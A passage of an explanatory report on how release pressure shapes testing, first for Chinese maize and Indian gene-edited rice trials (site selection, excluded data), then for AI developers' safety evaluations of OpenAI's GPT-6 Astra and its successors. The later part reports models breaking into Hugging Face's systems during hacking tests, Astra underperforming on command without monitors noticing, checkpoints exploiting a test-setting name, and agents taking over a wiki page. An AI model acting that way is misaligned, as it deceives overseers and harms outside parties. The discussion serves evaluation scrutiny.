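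Henan published results that October. Officials had scrapped one consortium trial, ordered three consortiums to correct their faults and voided the data on 70 varieties. They also merged the province's 12 maize consortiums into six and limited how many varieties these could test. Henan approved 195 varieties in 2025, 14.1% fewer than the year before. It had also raised its standards for yield and disease resistance, so the fall can't be attributed to the inspections alone.

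Seventy is large beside 195 approvals, but the province does not explain why it voided the data. Hail or a badly sown field can make data useless without any dishonesty. The campaign also targeted trials that companies ran themselves, and nobody has published a matching count of faults in the official trials. If inspectors visit one kind of trial more often, they will find more faults there even if both kinds are equally bad.

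Henan also withdrew approval from 196 varieties in 2025, one more than it approved. It withdraws approval when farmers no longer grow a variety, or when the variety proves seriously defective or risky to grow. Withdrawals are therefore weak evidence about company trials in particular. Beijing's *2026 List of Withdrawn Varieties* includes at least 19 wheats that the city approved between 2005 and 2015, before the reform took effect. Most of them came from universities and public institutes.

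Enforcement since then has mostly concerned other offences. *Selling Fake Seed, Exporting Without a Licence* (Gu, 2026) lists six model cases that the ministry publicised in October 2026, none of which involved an approval trial. In one case, seed sold as onion and planted on about 34 hectares grew almost entirely into a different plant, the Welsh onion. In another, a company used false documents to register a sunflower that was genetically the same as a competitor's variety. Sunflowers are not among the five crops that need approval, so the company did not have to put its variety through an approval trial. New ministry rules that took effect in November 2026 set bans of one to three years for deceit, but they cover applications for breeders' rights, not approval trials.

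### The comparison that would settle it

The approval counts and licence fees are not broken down by the kind of trial a variety passed. To find out whether company trials overstated the performance of the companies' own varieties, someone would need to take varieties that passed each kind of trial in the same year and region, and grow them side by side in new trials that no breeder controlled.

Comparing how much each variety's advantage over the check shrinks between the approval trial and the new one would reveal more than comparing final yields alone. Green-channel companies are usually the larger ones, so their varieties might really be better, even if the companies had exaggerated the results. Some shrinkage is normal even after an honest trial, because varieties that pass have usually had some luck as well as merit. Suppose varieties from official trials beat the check by 6% at approval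 and 4% afterwards, while those from company trials beat it by 8% and then 3%. The official varieties would have lost two percentage points and the company ones five. If both kinds of trial had been equally noisy and equally selective, the additional three points would measure the bias.

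## What do India's disputed crop trials show?

Chinese officials have reported how many company trials they scrapped, but not what those trials yielded. In India, the Indian Council of Agricultural Research (ICAR) publishes its rice trial results in annual reports. In October 2025 a campaign group used those reports to accuse ICAR of "scientific fraud" over two gene-edited varieties that ICAR's own institutes had bred. Nobody has shown that any of the yields were false. The dispute is mostly about which trial sites ICAR counted, and whether some of ICAR's claims hold depends on that choice.

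### How the national rice trials work

ICAR's rice project began in 1965 and now tests more than 1,200 breeding lines a year. Breeders nominate the lines. ICAR's *Guidelines for Testing Crop Varieties under the All-India Coordinated Crop Improvement Projects* (Tandon, Sharma and colleagues, 2015) tells them to submit all the results of their own earlier trials. Seed companies can enter lines for a fee, with approval from the crop's annual meeting.

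Project staff send the coded seed to between five and 30 sites, which they choose from 45 project-funded centres and more than 100 voluntary ones. The codes should hide which plots hold an ICAR variety, but a line that flowers well before its neighbours may still be easy to recognise.

The codes offer less protection at the next step, when ICAR decides which sites are "qualified" and counts only those. It bases the decision on reports from a multidisciplinary team of experts that visits the sites, on whether the plants were under enough stress (from salt, for example), and on each trial's statistics. In its reply to the campaigners, ICAR did not say whether the people who chose which sites to count were still working from codes. Whoever wrote the 2024 annual report was not working from codes, because the passage on omitted sites refers to "the genome-edited line".

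An ordinary line needs three years of trials alongside at least three check varieties: a long-established national variety, the latest release for the zone, and a local favourite. Tandon and colleagues want the trials to be precise enough to detect a yield difference of 5–10%, but concede that practice fell short in several crops, with plots that were too small and no record of how severe drought or other stress had been.

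### The two varieties

India's agriculture minister announced the varieties on 4 May 2025. ICAR's agricultural research institute in New Delhi had bred Pusa DST-1 from MTU 1010, a popular southern rice. ICAR's rice institute in Hyderabad had bred DRR Dhan 100, known as Kamala, from Samba Mahsuri, another popular southern rice. Both institutes used CRISPR, a tool for making precise changes to a plant's own DNA.

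In *Union Agriculture Minister Shri Shivraj Singh Chouhan Announces Two Genome-Edited Rice Varieties* (2025), ICAR promised a 19% increase in yield and better tolerance of drought and salt. It said Kamala would mature 20 days earlier than its parent and Pusa DST-1 would yield 9.66% to 30.4% more on saline and alkaline soils.

ICAR was therefore promoting varieties that it had both bred and tested. A group of 20 agricultural scientists soon called the announcement premature, according to Down To Earth's *Agri scientists warn against “premature release” of gene-edited rice*. The Coalition for a GM-Free India, a network of activists, farmers and scientists, made the accusation of fraud on 30 October. ICAR dismissed it the same day and answered it point by point in November in a statement published by the Press Information Bureau.

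### What the rules fixed in advance

Both varieties went through a special trial for near-isogenic lines, which differ from an existing variety in only one or a few traits. According to ICAR, the rice project approved the current rules for these trials in 2017, at its group meeting in Jorhat, Assam. ICAR began its gene-editing research on the two parent varieties in 2018, so the project did not write the rules to rescue these results.

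Under the rules as ICAR describes them, trials compare a new line with its parent instead of the usual check varieties. The line must match the parent in yield and in grain and cooking quality, and beat it on the trait the breeder set out to improve. Only results from the target environment count, meaning sites in the states where the parent was officially released. For both rices this is Zone VII, which covers southern India. Two years of trials are enough.

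ICAR can use these rules to answer several of the coalition's complaints. The coalition averaged yields over the whole country, which ICAR called "not only unscientific, but also misleading". ICAR has the better case here, since nobody expects a southern rice to do well everywhere and the rules had set the region beforehand. Down To Earth's *ICAR’s claims exposed by its own data* describes a second letter, in which the coalition objected that ICAR had skipped the third year of testing. But the general guidelines cover near-isogenic lines in a separate section, so the three-year rule may never have applied.

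The coalition also complained that local check varieties had yielded more than Kamala. ICAR replied that the rules for these trials exclude local checks because they may differ from the new line in growing time and grain type. That is a fair reason not to use them to measure the edit's effect, but excluding them is less helpful to a farmer, who could choose the local variety instead.

ICAR's defence depends on Zone VII, but it also promoted the varieties for other zones. In May it announced that they were for 14 states, eight of them in the eastern and central zones (III and V). ICAR has since dismissed the coalition's figures from outside Zone VII, while citing a 47% advantage for Kamala at two sites in Zone V.

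ICAR's summary of the rules includes little about how to choose sites within the target region. A site had to be properly run, sufficiently stressed and statistically sound, but ICAR gives no numerical cut-offs for any of these criteria. People had to decide during or after the season whether each site met them.

### Pusa DST-1 in normal fields and salty ones

Pusa DST-1 had to match its parent, MTU 1010, in normal fields and beat it in saline or alkaline ones. In normal fields in 2023, it yielded 4.6% less than MTU 1010 on average across all sites, according to the coalition's figures as ICAR quotes them. Down To Earth's *Centre’s claims about gene-edited rice varieties don’t match up*, which reports the coalition's analysis, puts the gap at 4.8%. ICAR found that Pusa DST-1 yielded 0.28% more than MTU 1010 at the 13 sites in the target region.

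ICAR counts 21 sites in all. If the parent yielded about the same at each, Pusa DST-1 must have yielded roughly 12.5% less than its parent at the eight sites outside the region. Under the 2017 rules, those sites don't affect approval in the south, though their results would matter a good deal to farmers in the other eight states.

ICAR adds that even the national shortfall was not statistically significant. This is weak reassurance, because a trial designed to detect differences of 5–10% can easily miss a real loss of 4.6%. Noisy trials make it easier for a line to pass when it only has to match its parent.

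The coalition makes too much of another figure, that Pusa DST-1 did worse than its parent at 12 of 20 sites. If the two varieties were equally good, Pusa DST-1 would still do worse at 12 or more of 20 sites about a quarter of the time.

The case for the variety therefore depends on the stress trials. ICAR ran none in 2023 because it did not have enough seed, according to the annual report cited by Ray in *ICAR’s claims on genome-edited rice varieties not scientific*. ICAR says that its rules require only one year of data on the improved trait. The stress data come from 2024 alone, and extra sites can't make up for having only one season. The table gives ICAR's results for the target region.

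| Soil | Sites counted | Sites ICAR says it left out | Pusa DST-1 (kg/ha) | MTU 1010 (kg/ha) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkaline | 5 | None named | 3,731 | 3,254 | +14.7% |
| Inland saline | 1 | 1 | 3,508 | 3,199 | +9.7% |
| Coastal saline | 2 | 3 | 2,493 | 1,912 | +30.4% |

The range in the announcement, 9.66% to 30.4%, therefore came from three sites in one season. The lower figure is from the only inland site, Gangavathi in Karnataka, and the higher is the average of two coastal sites.

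ICAR had a good reason for leaving out the second inland site, Vytilla in Kerala. Heavy rain had kept salt stress there too low to test salt tolerance. The annual report records this reason, which does not depend on which variety was ahead. But Vytilla is also one of the two sites that ICAR counted for coastal salinity the same season. The two trials may have been in different fields or sown at different times. ICAR did not explain in its reply why it counted one trial and not the other, and it gave no salt measurements for either.

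The coastal result depends most heavily on the choice of sites. One table in ICAR's annual report shows no yield advantage in any zone, but a later summary table shows a 30% gain in the southern zone. ICAR explains that the first table covered all the zones, which are not the basis for its recommendation, but the contradiction remains because the southern zone was one of them. Removing three sites (Machilipatnam, Puducherry and Karaikal) changed the southern figure. ICAR attributes the removals to low stress or the monitoring team's report, but does not say which reason applied to which site.

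Even if it was right to exclude all three sites, 30% is a misleading figure to give farmers, because they buy seed before they know how much rain will fall. If the new line yields 30% more than its parent at two sites and no more at the three where the salt stayed low, its average advantage is about 12%, or less if the parent also yields more in the wetter fields.

For alkaline soil, the coalition says that the parent yielded more than Pusa DST-1 at five of eight sites across three zones, and that ICAR used a wrong average for one zone to show a gain. Five of the eight sites would be the southern ones in the table. If the coalition's count is right, the parent must have won at two or more of these, since only three sites are elsewhere. Pusa DST-1 could still have the higher southern average if it won by a wide margin at the other southern sites. ICAR repeated its averages without showing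 the yields behind them, though five pairs of yields would have settled whether the disputed average was wrong.

The announcement also promised drought tolerance. ICAR's reply contains no yields from a drought trial.

### Kamala and the missing sites

Kamala's case is easier to describe, because ICAR claims it yields more than its parent in ordinary fields. The next table compares ICAR's results with the coalition's figures for the same zones. Kharif is the monsoon season and rabi is the winter season.

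| Season and zone | Sites counted | Kamala (kg/ha) | Samba Mahsuri (kg/ha) | ICAR's difference | Coalition's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kharif 2023, Zone VII (south) | 7 | 5,270 | 4,829 | +9.1% | +4.3% |
| Kharif 2023, Zone III (east) | 5 | 3,575 | 3,097 | +15.4% | Significantly worse |
| Kharif 2023, Zone V (centre) | 2 | 7,905 | 5,375 | +47.1% | Significantly worse |
| Rabi 2023–24, target region | 8 | 5,243 | 4,299 | +22.0% | – |
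| Kharif 2024, Zone VII (south) | 6 | 4,961 | 4,494 | +10.4% | – |

The first row matters most because both sides are describing the same variety, season and region. Dropping sites within the south raised Kamala's advantage from 4.3% to 9.1%, and the 2017 choice of region did not affect that increase. ICAR reports that Kamala led by 441 kg, more than the 308 kg needed for statistical significance. But a significance test on seven sites can't correct for how those sites were chosen.

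ICAR says it tested Kamala at 23 sites in the 2023 monsoon season and counted the results from 14. Kamala beat its parent at 13 of these and matched it at the other, in Bihar. The coalition examined 19 sites and found that Kamala did worse at eight. If ICAR's count of 23 and the coalition's count of eight are both right, at least seven of those eight sites must be among the nine that ICAR left out. A random choice of nine sites from the 23 would include at least seven of the eight about once in a thousand tries.

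ICAR's selection wasn't random, but it could have an innocent explanation. Kamala flowers earlier than its parent, Samba Mahsuri, so a storm or pest attack at the wrong time might spoil a trial and hurt Kamala more. Some of the nine sites may also be in zones that neither variety is meant for. ICAR could clear this up by listing the nine sites with the reason for each, but its reply gives only the general criteria.

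ICAR says it counted sites partly on the "statistical significance" of their data, which is worrying because the phrase could mean two things. If it means that the trial was precise enough to be useful, it is a sensible test. If it means that the two varieties differed significantly at that site, it would exaggerate any real advantage. For example, Kamala might truly yield 100 kg per hectare more, with the difference measured at each site varying around that with a standard deviation of 300 kg. Keeping only the sites with a significant difference, in either direction, would then produce an average advantage of about 470 kg. ICAR probably did not apply the second meaning strictly, because it kept the Bihar site, where the varieties were level.

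For 2024 there is a more specific explanation. The trial included two entries of Samba Mahsuri, and according to the annual report, ICAR excluded sites where their results differed. This is a clever check, because two lots of the same variety should yield about the same in the same field. It should also be fair to both sides, because if the errors are random and equally large for each entry, the gap between the two doesn't indicate whether their average is too high or too low. But ICAR gives no limit for how far apart the results could be, and anyone who set the limit after seeing the yields could have chosen it to keep or drop a particular site.

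The accounts of 2024 are also hard to reconcile. According to the coalition's quotation from the annual report, ICAR assessed the line at only six sites. The coalition also takes a yield gain of 17.21% from the report. In its reply, ICAR gives a gain of 10.41% at six southern sites and adds results from Zones III and V.

Kamala's early maturity is easier to judge, because the dispute over sites hardly matters here. The announcement promised a lead of 20 days, and even at the sites ICAR chose, the gains were useful but not close to that. ICAR's averages for the southern zone show Kamala flowering ahead of its parent, Samba Mahsuri, by 12 days in the 2023 monsoon season, five or six days the following winter, and 5.5 days in the 2024 monsoon season. The coalition's averages for the whole country were 101 days for Kamala and 104 for Samba Mahsuri.

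### The coalition's case

The coalition opposes the technology as well as these trials. It has campaigned against genetically modified cotton, aubergine and mustard, and Rural Voice's *Activists Allege ICAR and Agriculture Ministry of Rigging Results* reports that it wants a moratorium on releasing gene-edited crops. ICAR calls this the coalition's "real grouse" and may be right. But the coalition worked from ICAR's own published data, so others can check its arithmetic whatever its motives.

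Some claims in circulation fail that check. Several reports, including The Wire's *'A Dangerous Pattern of Bad Science'*, say that Kamala's overall yield was 4% below its parent's. According to the coalition's complaint, as quoted by ICAR, that figure comes from a separate 2024 trial of rice sown directly in the field. Kamala is mainly for farmers who transplant seedlings into irrigated fields. The coalition answers that ICAR's annual report had no other full set of 2024 yields for Kamala.

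The News Minute's *India's gene-edited rice*, an opinion piece by another critic, makes a worse mistake. It says that Pusa DST-1 lost at 12 of 20 sites in 2023 and that ICAR used the other eight to claim a 30% gain. The eight sites ICAR used to promote the variety were actually the saline and alkaline ones from 2024.

ICAR accuses the coalition of cherry-picking too, by ignoring the winter season in which Kamala did best in the south. But the coalition may have included that season. Ray reports the coalition's claim that Kamala lost at eight of 14 sites "in 2024" and gained 2.8% on average, while a summary table showed 21%. ICAR's figure for that winter is 21.95%, so the two sides may be describing the same trials, with the coalition counting the sites that ICAR left out.

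The coalition has shown that ICAR's strongest claims depend on decisions about sites, and that ICAR has published only some of its reasons for those decisions. It has produced no evidence that someone invented figures or removed sites because the new rices had done badly there, which it would need to show fraud.

ICAR has invited researchers and farmers to visit the fields at its institutes and judge for themselves, and says more than 5,000 farmers have already visited. The visits are a poor substitute for the missing explanations, because the breeders' own institutes grow those crops. The coalition had asked for an independent review of the trial data and methods.

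### After the dispute

Venugopal Badaravada, who represented farmers on ICAR's governing body, said that only five to seven years of testing across India could establish tolerance of drought, salt or heat. ICAR removed him a day later, according to Down To Earth's column on the trial data. The order cited "frivolous, baseless" allegations and referred to complaints of corruption and nepotism that he had been making for months, so his comments about the rice may not have been the only reason.

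ICAR has also drafted new guidelines that would discourage its scientists from sending results to international journals unless they are fully confident in them, The Wire reports, citing the *New Indian Express*. A scientist familiar with the matter told the newspaper that ICAR might publish fewer but more credible papers. As reported, the draft addresses the wrong problem, because the disputed claims came from a minister's launch and ICAR's own publicity. Stricter rules for journal papers would not have changed which sites ICAR counted. If scientists became more reluctant to release data, outsiders would find the next dispute harder to examine.

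Farmers' harvests might eventually have shown who was right, but neither variety was on sale a year after the launch, according to Down To Earth's May 2026 column *The fossilised ICAR needs to be shaken up*. The column attributes this to the cost of licensing the CRISPR patents, whose owners allow free use only for research. An article from ICAR-IIRR, the institute that bred Kamala, mentions the variety's "successful development and commercialization" but gives no evidence that farmers are growing it.

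## Where can pressure to release affect an AI developer's tests?

An AI developer makes choices like ICAR's selection of trial sites throughout its testing. It picks the model version, the benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), the number of attempts and the deadline. In most of the documented cases, the developer seems to have broken no written rule, partly because it wrote the rules itself and left much room for judgment.

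### How GPT-6 Astra reached release

OpenAI's safety framework is called the Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful case for tracing the process because the company published dated notices along the way.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computers, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a model reaches this threshold for weapons or cyberattacks, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold would create a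 new kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) confirmed that this framework was still the foundation of its approach.

OpenAI tests checkpoints, saved copies of a model from different stages of training. For dangerous abilities, it also tests a "helpful-only" copy that does not refuse harmful requests, so that nobody mistakes a refusal for an inability. OpenAI's staff ran most of the tests in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Outside groups ran some, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security company that tested hacking skills.

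The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which recommends safeguards. OpenAI's top management can approve or reject the recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions and, according to OpenAI (2025), can delay a release until it is satisfied about safety. Everyone with a formal say works for OpenAI or sits on its board.

Astra went through this process in the weeks after an accident. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of other models, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The accident affected how OpenAI handled Astra.

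| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and pauses internal work on it that falls short of stricter security rules |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause in part of its training, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts a large training run |
| 1 September | OpenAI announces that Astra meets the Critical threshold and that its safeguards are sufficient for release |
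| 3 September | OpenAI begins the release with a limited set of organisations, and publishes the system card |
| 9 and 22 September | OpenAI corrects and expands the card |

From the first notice to the release took 27 days.

### Days or weeks

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the process, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to do safety testing that had once taken months. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation.

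The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, so its account of particular tests remains an allegation. The general direction is easier to establish, because OpenAI described it in the framework it published that same month. OpenAI wrote that it was releasing models more often and needed tests that could keep up, with occasional "deeper dives" to check that the quicker tests still worked. This plan is reasonable if the deeper checks happen often enough to catch a quick test that has stopped working.

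Some outside testers were still complaining in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks to study a model before release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, with a limit on how much anyone can use it. The article does not give the number of testers affected or name the developers responsible. Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side".

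A cap on use limits what a test can rule out. Suppose a model fails every one of *n* independent attempts at a harmful task. The highest success rate *p* that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, comes from:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With a cap of 50 attempts a day, testers can make 200 attempts in four days. If all of them fail, that rules out success rates above about 1.5%. In four weeks they can make 1,400 attempts, and if all of those fail, the limit drops to about 0.2%. The difference matters if a patient attacker can try thousands of times.

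Large faults show up much sooner. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for Astra's successor. SecureBio gained access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later, including its most important one, a serious weakness in the model's refusals. It received updated versions on 6 November and finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November. Eighteen days were enough to find a fault and check a repair, but the four days between the final report and the launch would have been very little time to fix anything new.

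### Which version the testers see

The weakness SecureBio found was in only one configuration of GPT-6.2 Astra. Like other recent OpenAI models, Astra has two layers of protection. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and separate filters, called classifiers, detect and block such requests. SecureBio asked the model to help get dangerous DNA sequences past DNA suppliers' screening. With the biology classifiers off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all.

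The full set of safeguards blocked every request throughout the assessment. A tester who could only try the model with all of them on would have reported a perfect result and missed the fault in the model's own refusals. Those refusals matter because attackers sometimes get round classifiers, and developers may switch classifiers off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on this test even without classifiers.

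Developers often change a model late in testing, and a change made to fix one problem can cause another. OpenAI disclosed in the overview of its November system card that it had adjusted what both new models would refuse after they became easier to trick into giving harmful help. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes about AI and is often critical of OpenAI, discusses the overview in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and credits the company for reporting this plainly. Test results from before such an adjustment may not describe the model that customers get.

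A developer can also release a stronger version without publishing separate tests of it. On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and the more powerful GPT-5.4 Pro, but OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names only the first. The online post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for many dangerous tasks and that, as far as its authors knew, OpenAI had not tested it for safety. They later added that the gap went back at least to the earlier model o3-pro. The lack of a card for Pro does not prove that OpenAI skipped the tests, since a company can run tests without publishing them.

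OpenAI said in its GPT-5.5 system card, updated in April 2026, that the Pro version was the same underlying model using extra computing power to work on a problem along several lines in parallel. OpenAI therefore generally treated the ordinary version's safety results as "strong proxies" for Pro's, and tested Pro separately where it thought this setup could change the risk.

OpenAI is allowed to use its own judgement in treating the ordinary version as a proxy for the Pro version. Whether this is good enough depends on how it tested the ordinary version. If the Pro version makes eight attempts in parallel and can recognise a successful one, it may be far more dangerous than a single-attempt score would indicate. But if the original test already took the best of eight attempts, the result would cover much of that extra ability. Some of Astra's hacking tests did count the best of four or five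 attempts.

### How hard the testers try

Astra's results in biology suggest that OpenAI took elicitation seriously. To look for Critical ability, OpenAI had the model predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments. OpenAI tested both the ordinary and helpful-only versions, and for the first test it stated that it was reporting the better of the two scores.

| Prediction task | Astra | Helpful-only Astra | Earlier model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Indicative threshold |
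|---|---|---|---|---|
| How mutations change a protein's function (share of variation explained) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter mammal cells (composite score) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.75 |
| How a virus of bacteria evolves (error, so lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | – | 9.40 |

Using the better score protects against a tester happening to choose a weak version, but not against both versions underperforming on purpose. OpenAI found that when it told Astra to do this, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. There is no evidence that Astra underperformed on purpose in the biology tests, where nobody had asked it to, but a developer that relies on low scores has to consider the possibility. Under OpenAI's framework, the developer can either find a way of testing that overcomes the underperformance or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's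 real ability.

Astra's score on an older test is poor evidence of safety. The model was given five candidate proteins at a time and had to work out which would bind to a target. Exactly one of each five was a true binder, although the model was not supposed to have that information. OpenAI had set the danger line at 30%. Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Naming one protein at random each time would find the true binder 20% of the time. Unless the scoring was much stricter than the description suggests, a score of zero probably reflects how Astra approached the task (perhaps by naming several binders, or none) more than its knowledge of proteins.

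OpenAI has retired this test because the name of a setting in the test software included the words "single_true", and some interim checkpoints had inferred from it that there was only one right answer. OpenAI had been preparing replacements before it began testing Astra, so an inconvenient score was not the reason for dropping the test.

### Choosing the benchmarks

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) has the best data on how developers select which tests of usefulness to highlight, where they want high scores. In the announcements of 139 models released in 2025, 11 developers highlighted 231 different benchmarks. About 146 of these (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and about 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one model's announcement.

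Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks more as flexible support for a story of progress than as standard measurements. Their counts are consistent with that explanation but do not prove it. A benchmark released in December had little chance to appear twice, and an image generator needs different tests from a programming assistant. The researchers did not see the scores that developers left out, so they could not measure how much better the selection made any developer look. They also excluded the developers' more technical model cards, where much of the safety testing appears.

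Singh and colleagues (2025) studied selection more directly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta had privately tested 27 variants there before releasing its Llama 4 models. A developer that does this can publish the best score and withhold the rest. Even if all 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard errors above the true level by chance. The ranking's operators replied that they invited every developer to submit more models for testing. That addresses unequal access better than it addresses the statistical problem, because the published best score would still be too high if every developer did the same.

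Developers can also change how they run a benchmark while keeping its name. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real programming problems. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, it used all 500, removed the tool and turned off the model's reasoning mode. For Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning on and averaged the model's score over 25 runs, then went back to five runs for Opus 4.7. OpenAI has used only 477 of the problems from o3-mini onward.

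Some of these changes matter more than others. Averaging more runs makes a score steadier without raising it, and a team that loses a few runs to faulty equipment just before a launch may sensibly report the rest. Leaving problems out can inflate a score. If a model solves 80% of 477 problems and would have failed the 23 left out, its score on all 500 is 76.3%, a difference that could easily reverse the order of two rival models. Turning on reasoning or adding tools can change what the model can do, which makes comparisons with older scores unreliable even when every setting is disclosed.

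OpenAI slightly changed the scoring of one of Astra's tests for dangerous ability, and reported that this had raised the results a little. The test, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web programs in the Chrome browser, into working attacks. OpenAI changed the scoring to match the benchmark's public ranking. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI warned that the figure might be inflated because the model seemed to remember some old flaws from its training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one.

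Commercial incentives do not always favour a low score on a dangerous test. A high hacking score counts against releasing a model, but it also helps sell the model to security professionals. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the same 100% hacking score among the model's achievements, beside its scores in mathematics. A developer trying to keep Astra below the Critical threshold is also unlikely to have chosen scoring that favoured the model.

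To deal with the memory problem, OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from 20 serious flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

Small differences in set-up can also change a comparison between models. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a very hard task would attack systems outside its assignment. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported a rate of 56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch announcement reported 48% for what appears to be the same test or a closely related one. Both reported zero for Astra, so the conclusion did not change, but a reader cannot tell from the two figures which conditions caused the difference.

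### Results near the threshold

OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking refers to "many" well-protected critical systems without giving a number, so someone has to decide when test scores and expert opinions show that a model has met it. OpenAI took the cautious view on 7 August 2026 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. Preliminary test results were strong enough that the company said it "cannot rule out" Critical ability, and it tightened security before reaching a conclusion. Its experts later watched the model, Astra, break into a hardened browser and take full control of an operating system, and OpenAI rated it Critical.

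This is the clearest documented case of a developer interpreting an uncertain test result against its own commercial interest. OpenAI could have waited for more tests, and few people outside the company would have known. But it had just suffered a public security failure, which made a cautious interpretation easier to defend internally.

The threshold for self-improvement leaves more room for judgment. A model reaches High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, by its own measures, had met its goal of an "automated research intern". By mid-August, its researchers were using 3.1 workdays of AI agent effort per human workday. Yet OpenAI released Astra that month without a High rating for self-improvement. It first released a model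 with that rating in November, according to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

The two positions may be consistent. An intern is less capable than a mid-career engineer, and the company may have been using better models internally than the one it sold. OpenAI also had little to gain from a low rating on self-improvement, because a high rating would have required the same stronger security that Astra's hacking skills already required. A more worrying case would be a model whose only dangerous ability is near a threshold, because a single judgment would then determine whether its developer had to pay for safeguards or delay the launch.

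OpenAI uses "indicative" thresholds for the biology tests, based on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and admits that they are difficult to set. Astra scored well below all of them, so their exact values made no difference this time. A future model that scores 0.58 against a threshold of 0.60 will be harder to judge. OpenAI could apply the threshold as written, or argue that a score so close to a rough estimate should count as reaching it.

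### Changing the threshold

A developer can also rewrite its framework. OpenAI revised its own in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Under the earlier version, it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Experts disagreed about the revision, and some praised OpenAI for publishing its framework when it had no obligation to.

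The argument for the change is that holding back a model protects hardly anyone if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But a second source can still add to the harm, for example by lowering the price or reaching more people. Also, if two developers follow the new rule, the first to release a dangerous model gives the other a reason to relax its safeguards, and each has reason to worry that the other will go first.

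OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the gravest risks, with stronger requirements for showing that safeguards are good enough. It also attaches conditions to the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its requirements in response to a rival. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

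The same revision moved some dangers out of the main system, including a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources and resist being shut down. OpenAI had tracked this ability as part of a wider category called "model autonomy", but now made it a research topic without its own threshold. OpenAI explained that its account of how such abilities could cause severe harm was not yet mature enough. This may be right, but it leaves no agreed test result at which the danger would hold up a release. Self-improvement, which had been in the same category, stayed in the main system and got its own thresholds.

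OpenAI was entitled to make these changes because the framework was its own policy. The record contains no evidence that it made them so it could release a particular model. By August 2026 it was planning another revision to extend safeguards across training as well as release.

### When the report comes out

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in late March 2025 but did not publish the model card, its equivalent of a system card, until mid-April. For about three weeks, people could use the model without seeing Google's account of its safety tests. Google told critics that the March version was experimental, that it had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

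In 2023 Google promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public models, so critics called the delay a broken promise. The report was clearly late, but whether Google broke its promise depends on whether an experimental version that the public can use counts as a release. There is a strong case that it does, because a user can do the same harm with a model whatever its label.

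OpenAI published Astra's system card on the day of release, then kept revising it. On 9 September it added an explanation of which alignment tests (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) it had built after training the model. It also explained how the test based on the Hugging Face break-in related to that training. These details matter for interpreting Astra's perfect score on that test, because a model trained on similar situations may behave well mainly because it recognises them. OpenAI removed a confusing chart the same day. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on a set of health questions because it had run the test with the wrong settings.

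Nothing about these corrections suggests concealment, and OpenAI deserves credit for the public change log. But the corrections do show how errors can get through when a long technical document has to be finished in time for a launch. By 9 September OpenAI had been releasing the model for six days, and most of the people who would ever read the card had probably read the first version.

Outside testers' findings can be published even later. SecureBio gave OpenAI its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra four days before the launch but did not post its public summary until 2 December, 15 days after the launch. In September, Fortune reported that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that OpenAI had failed to disclose this. The takeover was an incident, not a test result, but it is relevant because a model's behaviour in use can contradict what its developer found in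 testing.

### When OpenAI held back

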